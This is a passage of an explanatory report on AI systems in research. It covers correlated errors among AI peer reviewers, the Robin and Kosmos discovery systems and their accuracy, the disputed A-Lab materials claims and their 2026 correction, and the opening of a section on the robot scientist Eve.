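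A judge can also give stable verdicts because it fails nearly every submission. In a consistency test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade to 86.5 percent of agents' research submissions in all four runs, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual questions behind the grades. Its disagreements between runs more often fell on questions that decided whether a submission passed, while GPT-6 Astra's more often concerned submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

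### When AI reviewers agree

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a test of correlated error among AI reviewers, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences.

The eight models' reviews together still omitted 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. As a panel, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is useful, since an ICLR paper usually gets only slightly more reviews (four), but it is far below the panel's size of eight. Giving the models each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

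Wei and colleagues also had nine AI adjudicators make accept-or-reject decisions from the reviews. In one case, the adjudicators read AI reviews and unanimously accepted a paper that the conference had rejected. A majority rejected it when given the original human reviews instead. Across all submissions, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision 11.2 percent of the time after reading AI reviews and 5.8 percent of the time after reading human reviews.

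The comparison is biased towards the human reviews because the conferences read them before making their decisions. The conferences could also have been wrong. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) notes that in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, a second human committee changed 23 percent of decisions. The 11.2 percent is therefore not an error rate, but it does show that nine AI adjudicators can agree unanimously and still differ from the conference's decision.

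The formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth, applied earlier to nine model judges, follows from the variance of the panel's average. If each of $M$ reviewers' errors has variance $s^2$, and any two have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average combines $M$ individual variances with $M(M-1)$ shared terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)rs^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

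Adding reviewers shrinks only the part divided by $M$. With $r = 0.6$, nine reviewers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and ninety are equivalent to about 1.65. The limit is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, however many reviewers are added.

The formula covers only random errors. If every reviewer also scores papers $b$ points too high, then the average is $b$ points too high as well, and its expected squared error is

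$$b^2 + s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Averaging more reviews doesn't shrink the first term. The two models in Alharbi's audit scored clear rejections about 3.7 points higher than people did. If the people were right, averaging a thousand reviews by those models would still leave a clear rejection's score about 3.7 points too high.

Individual human reviewers make large errors, but they probably share fewer of them than runs of the same model do, so adding a person helps more than adding another run. Human reviewers can also share biases. The people who wrote about the amyloid belief had mostly read the same reviews and would probably have approved each other's citations.

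Pooling criticisms works better than averaging scores because only one reviewer has to notice a mistake. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 errors and all eleven together found 93. The gain came from using different systems, since running the same model three times found no further errors.

Even in that pool, the eleven systems often missed the same errors. All eleven missed 7 in 100 errors, compared with about 1 in 6,500 expected if every error had been equally hard and the systems had missed errors independently. Pooling also produces more comments, 3,641 for the ten papers, and someone has to sort the real problems from the rest.

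Reviewers can share a mistake because they all received the same incomplete material. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that searched company filings for loan conditions with a numerical limit. A full reading confirmed such a limit in 138 of 140 sampled filings where all four systems had reported one, but also found one in 16 of 220 where all four had reported none. Each of these 16 misses came from rules the systems shared, such as which passages to select, and not from overlooking a limit in text they had read, so replacing one model with a better one would not have prevented it.

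A conference can estimate how many good papers all its AI reviewers missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions, and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first reviewer alone chose 30, the second alone chose 30, and both chose 6. If the two choose independently, the second picks the same proportion of good papers whether or not the first picked them. The number $x$ that all three missed then satisfies

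$$\frac{6}{30} = \frac{30}{x}, \qquad \text{so } x = 150.$$

If the first two reviewers tend to like the same papers, the true number is higher than 150. The conference would then have missed more good papers than it accepted, and the experts' approval of 60 percent of the nominations would not reveal this. Confirming the estimate would require experts to read a sample of the rejected papers, which Agents4Science did not do.

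### What the manuscript can reveal

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort ten criteria that conferences commonly ask reviewers to judge by whether the evidence exists when the decision is due. Only completeness of reporting gets their top rating, because a reviewer can check it directly in the manuscript. Evidence on technical correctness, methods and reproducibility is limited. They argue that questions of novelty and significance have no reliable answer yet.

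AI reviewers seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, concludes that an AI referee can tell whether a paper is right and clearly written, "but not whether it matters". Weak judgment of novelty and significance was also the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews at AAAI. In principle, though, a reviewer can establish more than whether a paper is complete. Skepthical and GPT-5.5 found most of the planted numerical errors, and anyone can confirm a contradiction between an abstract and a table.

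Other faults leave no sign in the manuscript. If two papers have the same text, but one reports a real experiment and the other an invented one, a reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell which is which. More skill or more reviewers would not help.

If $v$ is the share of faults that leave some sign in the manuscript, and $d$ is the share of those that a reviewer finds, then the reviewer finds a fraction $vd$ of all faults. Suppose half of the faults leave a sign. A perfect reviewer would then catch only half of all faults, and a reviewer who improves from finding 40 percent of the faults that leave a sign to finding 80 percent would go from catching 20 percent of all faults to catching 40 percent.

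Nobody knows what $v$ is for real papers, whether people or machines wrote them. Planted errors can't be used to estimate it, because researchers choose errors that a reader could notice. Finding the rest requires evidence beyond the paper, such as the trace logs and code that made Luo and colleagues' auditor more accurate.

Human reviewers who see only the manuscript have the same upper limit. They may get closer to it in some fields, since someone who has run a similar experiment may recognise an implausible yield or know which control usually fails. AI reviewers can get closer by recalculating every table without tiring. Most other differences depend on what the venue allows. For example, King and Worthington's human reviewers could consult supplementary files that the AI did not receive, but a journal could give those files to either.

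Human and AI reviewers can also ask for missing tests. No one could have detected the sodium in polywater just by reading the papers, but a good reviewer could have asked for a chemical analysis of the liquid.

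## Robin and Kosmos, one team's systems with and without a laboratory step

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, the drug-finding system whose cycle includes laboratory tests. Many of the same people then built Kosmos, which works only from published papers and data a scientist supplies. Kosmos belongs to Edison Scientific, a company FutureHouse spun out in November 2025. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, FutureHouse explains that donations were the wrong way to pay for a commercial product, and that the same two people would lead both organisations at first.

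Comparing Robin with Kosmos comes close to comparing one approach with and without a laboratory. The comparison is not controlled, because Kosmos is newer, uses far more computing and has been applied to many more subjects.

### Robin's search for an eye drug

Robin's developers tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. The dry form has few treatments and is much more common than the "wet" form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow behind the retina.

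In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle that starts with only the name of the disease. A literature agent called Crow answered general questions about it from 151 papers. Robin then listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each, and a language model compared these proposals in pairs. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that swallows worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, works poorly in patients, so Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.

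After a further search of about 400 papers, Robin named 30 existing compounds. A second literature agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each, and the language model compared the compounds in 300 of the 435 possible pairs. Robin used the results to rate the compounds much as Co-Scientist does with Elo, but calculated all the ratings at once instead of updating them after each comparison. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten candidates were also in human experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. However, another language model had written the judging model's instructions from experts' choices, so the agreement shows that the judging model had learned their preferences, and only laboratory tests could show whether those preferences were good.

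People ran the experiments. They grew ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human RPE cells, and exposed them to a drug for an hour. They then added particles that glow only in acid, so a particle lights up after a cell has swallowed it and moved it into its acidic digestive compartment. Three hours later, an instrument measured the glow of at least 4,000 cells or other objects per sample. Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, compared the treated cells with untreated ones.

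In the first round, the compound Y-27632 nearly doubled phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin used the results to propose new candidates, and the best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. This process meets the conditions for experimental closure because the assay could rule out a candidate and its result shaped the next round.

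Accounts differ on how many candidates were tested, so the number of failures is uncertain. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five candidates in the first round and ten in the second. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that the first round had ten. The preprint's list of drugs contains 20 treatments, which would fit ten in each round. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, counts two successes. On that count, either 13 of 15 or 18 of 20 candidates failed, even though all had come through a literature search and most or all had ranked highly in a tournament.

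### A real effect and a wrong number

The May 2025 preprint reported that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, according to Finch's analysis. A human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold, which the preprint gave in brackets. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that in the published version Finch's figure is 1.89-fold and the human scientist's is still 1.75-fold.

The drug had an effect, but the first AI analysis put the increase at 650 percent when it was probably closer to 75 percent. Analysts of such data have to decide which of the recorded particles are single living cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues warn that different choices can change the conclusion. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain the gap. A second person exposed the error by working from the raw data. Another run of the assay might not have exposed it,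 because the fault was probably in the analysis and not in the measurement.

Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is also doubtful. The team used the highest concentration it found in the literature for each drug, so the cells received five times as much ripasudil as Y-27632 (100 micromolar versus 20). Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer exposure.

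Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how ROCK inhibitors work. The team treated cells with Y-27632 and sequenced their RNA, which shows how active each gene is. Finch found that the gene *ABCA1* had become about three times as active. The probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was around $10^{-83}$. The finding is interesting because *ABCA1* makes a pump that removes cholesterol and other fats from cells, and fatty deposits are a feature of macular degeneration.

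The tiny probability concerns only whether the gene's activity changed. To test whether that change helps cells swallow more, the team could disable *ABCA1* and repeat the assay. Ghareeb and colleagues present the experiment in their abstract as a way to explain ripasudil's effect, but the cells had received the other drug.

The assay showed that two ROCK inhibitors make cultured human RPE cells take up more particles over three hours. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, which RPE cells clear away in the eye, but the team used commercial particles because they were available. Nobody has yet shown that the drug increases phagocytosis in a living eye, that the increase would slow a disease that develops over years, or that patients could safely take enough of it for that purpose.

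### Was the idea new?

Critics soon pointed out that other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, cites a 2017 review of ROCK as a drug target in retinal diseases. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran that the value of the work "rises and falls" with whether the hypothesis was new. He thought that anyone in the field would have recognised it as meaningful.

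The team replied that the earlier proposals concerned the wet form, where the aim is to stop blood vessels from growing. To its knowledge, nobody had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the dry form. Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, took it as a compliment when critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. But the team conceded that the idea was not as original as "move 37", a famously original move by a Go-playing program.

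The reply holds up, but it leaves only a small claim. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors, so the first round mostly confirmed a published result. A 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann had also shown that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack a receptor needed for it. (Finnemann later joined the project and is a co-author of the *Nature* version, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery*, by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026.) Robin's remaining contribution was to connect these findings to dry macular degeneration and pick a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use in the eye. That may well be useful to patients, but a laboratory result cannot change how original it is.

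The published version adds a check of the team's findings in RPE stem cells taken directly from human tissue, which resemble the cells in a patient's eye more closely than a long-established cell line does. It also adds a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily clock. Rodriques and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. If KL001 counts as a success, the number of failures falls by one.

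Kording also doubted that Robin had automated discovery. People chose the particles, did the laboratory work, wrote Finch's instructions and wrote the paper. Nature Asia reported that by the time of publication, the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist were stressing that a scientist would always be involved.

### How Kosmos works

*Announcing Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025) calls Kosmos a major upgrade on Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run.

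Kosmos works in cycles, usually up to 20. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, and a separate agent handles each one by analysing data or searching the literature. Summaries of the results go into a shared store, which the developers call a world model, and Kosmos consults it when choosing the next tasks. At the end it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them links to a paper or to the code behind it, so a reader can trace an error to its source.

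Kosmos cannot order an experiment, but existing data can still disprove its hypotheses. In one run, it compared brain cells from young and old mice to find out why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable. It found that these neurons gradually lose a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell's membrane. Kosmos hypothesized that other flippases would make up for the loss, but dropped the idea when the data showed nine others declining as well. It then proposed that the fats end up on the outside of the cell, where they signal immune cells to eat the neuron.

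The team found the same decline in another group's mouse data and a similar one in human brains with early Alzheimer's disease. This is good evidence that the genes become less active, but gene activity alone cannot show whether immune cells then eat the neurons.

Given researchers' unpublished measurements of small molecules in the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos also reached the same main conclusion as they had, with almost identical estimates for the 15 most affected molecules. But it then argued that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Telling recycling from new production requires measurements over time, and the dataset recorded only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. Robin's developers could have gone back to the laboratory for more measurements, but Kosmos could only analyze the data it was given.

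### How many of its statements were right

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked independent scientists to judge them without seeing the code or references behind them. The scientists checked statements about data by doing their own analysis and statements about the literature by doing their own search. For interpretations, they assumed the facts in the report were correct and judged whether the conclusion reasonably followed. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

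| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only nineteen interpretations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Still, a gap this wide between interpretation and data analysis is unlikely to be due to chance.

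Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does worst at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. For example, one rejected statement concerned a kind of fat that made up 31.0 percent of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice, compared with 30.0 percent in mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm. The difference was statistically significant, and Kosmos presented it as a way for the brain to protect its membranes from cold. The evaluator objected that a change of one percentage point might be too small to protect anything. Untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 percent, and did not differ significantly from either group.

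A study of heart scarring shows the same difference between analysis and explanation. Kosmos searched genetic data for proteins that might influence the scarring and identified 32. A human analysis also identified 32, and 31 of them were the same. Kosmos then attributed the effect of the leading protein, SOD2, to a genetic variant that it said disrupts a binding site for a small RNA molecule, but current databases predict no such site at that position.

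There is a more general reason to expect this. A statement based on data analysis can be checked against the number Kosmos's code produced, and a statement based on the literature can be checked against the text its search found, but an interpretation goes beyond both. Kosmos can sometimes test an interpretation with a further analysis, as it did with the flippases, but the dataset often lacks the evidence that would count against it. Robin's laboratory step does not remove this problem either, as the untested role of *ABCA1* shows.

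The 57.9 percent figure may overstate how many of the inferences are true. The evaluators took the surrounding facts for granted and judged only whether the reasoning was sound, and a reasonable inference can still be false.

### A conclusion that rests on five statements

Suppose a conclusion depends on five statements from a Kosmos report. If each has a 79.4 percent chance of being right and the five are independent, the chance that all are right is

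$$0.794^5 \approx 0.32.$$

About two times in three, at least one of the five would be wrong. Five statements about data would all be right 46 percent of the time, and five interpretations only 6.5 percent. A more typical mixture of two data statements, two literature statements and one interpretation gives

$$0.855^2 \times 0.821^2 \times 0.579 \approx 0.29.$$

The five statements are probably not independent, though. One of the rejected data statements claimed a strong correlation that existed only because the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Anything else it calculated from the same values would probably be wrong too. Each line of argument in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims from eight or nine agent runs, or roughly three per run. If the five statements came from two runs, and all the statements from a run were right or wrong together, the chance that all five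 were right would be $0.794^2$, or 63 percent. If they all came from one run, it would be 79 percent.

Shared errors therefore raise the chance of a fully correct set above 32 percent, but they also mean that a reader who finds one mistake should expect others nearby. Selection can lower that chance, because scientists are more likely to notice a surprising conclusion, and a mistake can make a conclusion surprising.

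A conclusion can still hold when one of its supporting statements is wrong, if the remaining evidence is strong enough. But someone has to find the wrong statements and work out whether they affect the conclusion. At the measured rate, 25 claims would include about five errors. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automatic method can reliably do this checking and that it takes experts a long time. That qualifies their collaborators' estimate that a single run does about six months of a scientist's work.

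### An outside audit

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos picked with genes picked at random from the same data.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that protects against cancer. Across four types of cell, the correlation was weakly negative, and 76 percent of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be fairer because four data points are weak evidence either way. Four points can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would arise by chance one time in twelve.

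A second hypothesis was that two genes, *OGT* and *CDO1*, predict how breast cancer cells respond. *OGT* did no better than many random genes, but *CDO1* had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell types, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes equalled that. In the third test, a set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer better than about 98 percent of random sets did, but it did not separate high-risk from low-risk patients unusually well.

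Nusrat and Nusrat count *CDO1* as a clear success, though they acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data. If Kosmos found the gene by searching that data for strong correlations, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because any gene found that way will beat most random ones. This is post-hoc selection again, and testing *CDO1* on new cell types would avoid it.

### Kosmos in 2026

The version that these scientists tested has since been replaced. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls it "Legacy Kosmos". It took one instruction and then worked alone, and was known to answer a simple question about allergy tablets with an elaborate model of how the body processes the drug. The new version works mainly by writing and running code, discusses its approach with the user and accepts corrections along the way. A scientist can now stop a bad interpretation before the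 system builds on it. This may have raised the accuracy, but White and colleagues do not report a new test.

Several drug companies, including Incyte, reportedly use Kosmos. Edison Scientific (2026) announced in June that the system would help found new biotechnology companies. Such deals show that customers expect Kosmos to be useful. The drug companies have laboratories, so they can supply the step that Kosmos lacks, provided they send the results back and publish the failures. So far, few outsiders have seen this happen with any system. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review from August, describes the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

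## The A-Lab and its disputed new materials

Robin's developers caught a wrong number because a person analysed the same data as the software. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software both planned the experiments and interpreted the measurements. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Within days of its publication in *Nature*, chemists questioned whether the A-Lab had made most of these compounds and whether any of them were new.

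### How the A-Lab worked

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with calculated properties. According to the corrected version of the paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski and colleagues looked for compounds of at least three elements that were predicted to be stable or nearly so and were missing from the main database of known crystals. They also excluded compositions listed in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from over 24,000 papers. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in open air, and the team picked those with readily available ingredients.

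For each target, a program proposed up to five recipes based on 33,343 published ones. To make a magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, it took a recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium powder with nickel oxide. A second program predicted the furnace temperature.

Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then identified the compounds in the sample and estimated the amount of each. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab moved on to the next target. If not, another program worked out which ingredients had reacted with each other and planned a recipe that avoided the unhelpful reactions.

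This worked well for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes led to two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The program tried other ingredients, found a route through a different intermediate, and obtained a sample that was 75 percent target compound.

The A-Lab had experimental closure because a failed synthesis could count against a prediction and changed what the system tried next. Some failures also exposed faults in the calculations. After the A-Lab failed to make YbMoO₄, the team found that the Materials Project had modelled ytterbium poorly and that the compound is probably not stable.

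The A-Lab identified what it had made only through its software's reading of the X-ray data. A wrong reading could end the search too early. It could also affect later experiments, because the A-Lab kept a list of the reactions it had identified and skipped recipes whose outcomes it predicted from that list.

### Reading an X-ray pattern

The atoms in a crystal form layers that repeat at regular distances. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles. For a repeat distance $d$ and wavelength $\lambda$, the first such angle $\theta$ satisfies

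$$2d \sin\theta = \lambda.$$

The instrument records a peak at $2\theta$. The positions of the peaks show the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the measured one. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts details such as the layer spacing and the proportions of different compounds to bring the two patterns as close together as possible. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

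$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}} - y_i^{\text{calculated}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}})^2}},$$

where $y_i$ is the X-ray intensity at one angle and $w_i$ is the weight given to that point.

A low $R_{wp}$ does not prove that the structure is right, because another structure or a mixture may fit equally well. The formula also does not distinguish between kinds of misfit, so a small missing peak that rules out a structure can add less to $R_{wp}$ than slightly wrong peak shapes, which hardly matter.

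The A-Lab's software first identified the compounds by a vote among 100 variants of a neural network, each with a random half of some connections switched off. The variants had the same training, so they were prone to making the same errors, and no vote can distinguish two structures that produce the same pattern. A second program then carried out the refinement for dozens of unfamiliar materials. Szymanski and colleagues had trained it to lower $R_{wp}$ in as few steps as possible, using only eight patterns from samples of a single compound, and had tested it on only three mixtures of two other compounds.

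### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the first objections on social media and in a letter to *Nature*. In VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he described some of the A-Lab's calculated patterns as "utterly, completely different" from the data. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him in a fuller analysis.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the A-Lab's 41 compounds, plus two that its team had made by reheating samples by hand. The team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of those 36.

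| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. Two metals can alternate regularly, like the colours on a chessboard, or mix at random. Calculations are much easier for ordered arrangements, and the Materials Project contains only those. It can therefore list an ordered version of a well-known disordered material as a separate compound that nobody has made.

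Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds from reheated samples, shows how X-rays can reveal the difference. In the predicted structure, every second layer contains nickel, so the layers repeat every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). With the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, there should be a peak at

$$2\theta = 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1.54}{2 \times 4.20}\right) \approx 21.1^\circ.$$

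If magnesium and nickel are mixed at random, this peak disappears because all the layers are alike on average. The peak was missing from the measured pattern.

The composition was nevertheless right. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the mixture changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms for the pure magnesium compound to 4.172 for the pure nickel one. The sample's spacing was 4.203, which implies a nickel share of

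$$\frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 26\%,$$

close to the 25 percent in the recipe. The ingredients had combined in the intended proportions, but the product was a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. Five of the claimed compounds contain lead, antimony and another metal. Disordered versions have been known since the 1980s, and all five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt. In one of the five, the other metal is tin. Tin has one electron fewer than antimony, so X-rays barely distinguish the two, and the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. For another compound, the peak that would have shown the difference lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10.

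Repeating the experiments would not have exposed these errors. As with polywater, the material was real, and the same procedure would probably have produced it again, with the same misleading pattern. Finding the errors took people who knew which familiar compounds to consider, and they could do it quickly because the team had published its patterns and fits.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the team made three of the predicted compounds, including CaFe₂P₂O₉, a success rate of 5 percent, though one of the three came from a sample reheated by hand. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

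That conclusion is probably right, but some of the evidence for it is stronger than the rest. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, did not refit every pattern, and do not claim that their fits are definitive. A lack of evidence for order also does not prove disorder when X-rays can't distinguish the two. Their case that the paper had not shown the compounds to be new is much stronger, because anyone claiming a new material has to rule out the known ones first, and the A-Lab's analysis had not done so.

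### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. Ceder also co-founded Radical AI, which develops materials using AI (Nuwer, 2026, *Gerbrand Ceder*). According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team also said that by "novel" it had meant new to the A-Lab.

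That definition makes sense for testing a program that writes recipes, because the program's training data must not include the answer. But few readers of a paper about "novel materials" would have understood the term that way.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that the materials were "not necessarily new to science". They refitted the patterns by hand and now consider four of the compounds inconclusive. They also removed a fifth, which had been in the software's training data by mistake.

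| | Original paper, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Correction, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Predicted compound made | 41 | 3 | 36, with 4 inconclusive |
| New to science | Described as "novel" | 0 | No longer claimed |

The corrected paper's count of compounds made still differs widely from its critics' count, largely because the two use different definitions of success. The paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target, so it includes the mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. Leeman and colleagues consider that mixture a failure because the predicted ordered crystal never formed.

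The team's definition is reasonable for judging whether the A-Lab can combine ingredients into a chosen composition, but not for testing predictions of new materials. Disorder can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions, so a prediction about the ordered crystal may be wrong for the disordered one.

The new analysis was better than the first. The team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern, as the critics had said it should, and outside reviewers assessed the work. But the team used the original X-ray data, so it could not distinguish structures with nearly identical patterns.

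The correction also gives a rough idea of how reliable the software was. Of its 40 reported successes, 4 (10 percent) failed the team's lenient standard. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) gives 12 percent, which matches 5 out of 41 and so probably includes the compound removed for the training mistake.

### Autonomous materials laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same researchers have since built software that handles ambiguous patterns better. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with single known compounds, adds others one at a time, and runs a refinement on each promising combination. It stops when adding another compound no longer improves the fit enough, or at five compounds by default. If several combinations fit, it reports them all, and choosing between them requires a person's judgment or a further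 measurement.

For a supposedly new mixed crystal, Dara can also show how well a simple mixture of its known components would fit the X-ray data. It cannot recover information missing from those data. Fei and colleagues want to combine it with measurements of which elements are present, which would catch a missing ingredient but often miss a disordered arrangement of atoms.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, using an AI agent to interpret results and propose the next experiments. The lab also measures how well battery materials conduct ions. People still choose the direction of research and have to verify the results.

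Other laboratories search directly for a useful property. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for faster and more selective reactions. A claim about a catalyst's performance is easier to check than one about a new crystal, because chemists can measure what a catalyst produces without knowing exactly how its atoms are arranged. They would still need to know the structure to explain why the catalyst works.

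Governments are also paying for more of these systems. In October 2026, the US Department of Energy announced funding for a project on autonomous discovery in catalysis, led by the national laboratory SLAC (2026). SLAC also leads a project to build a shared platform for self-driving laboratories, according to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026).

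Making and confirming new crystals is still slow. The review *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has predicted millions of structures to be stable, but researchers have made only several hundred of them. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project at the Toyota Research Institute in which researchers used AI to screen a long list of candidates, chose six to make, and reported one new crystal. A group led from Singapore found two more of the same general type in 2025.

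Another Berkeley model may help with identification. *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the model predicts which compounds, including unwanted ones, will appear as a powder is heated. These predictions could give the software that reads the X-ray pattern a list of alternatives to rule out.

Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to check every pattern. Sending only the ambiguous patterns to an expert would save most of that work, but the software has to recognise them. In 2023, the A-Lab reported success for all four compounds whose results are now considered inconclusive.

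## Eve and other systems that revise hypotheses after their own experiments

Robots that test their own hypotheses are older than language models. The main results from Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes, appeared in 2009. Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs. King, who led both projects, explains that Eve focused more on searching efficiently through many compounds than on choosing between explanations.

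Any such system has to interpret negative results, which can mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment failed. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability $p$ of being true before the test, and the experiment works with probability $w$. If a working experiment always gives the right answer and a broken one always shows no effect, the probability that the hypothesis is true after a negative result is

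$$\frac{p(1-w)}{1-pw}.$$

If a hypothesis has a 50 percent chance of being true and is tested with an experiment that works 60 percent of the time, a negative result still leaves a 29 percent chance that it is true. A system that discards such hypotheses will be wrong that often unless it can tell whether the experiment worked.

### How Eve tests a hypothesis

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that its researchers had connected Eve to language models and automated reasoning. The study behind the announcement, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments on baker's yeast, which Adam had also studied.

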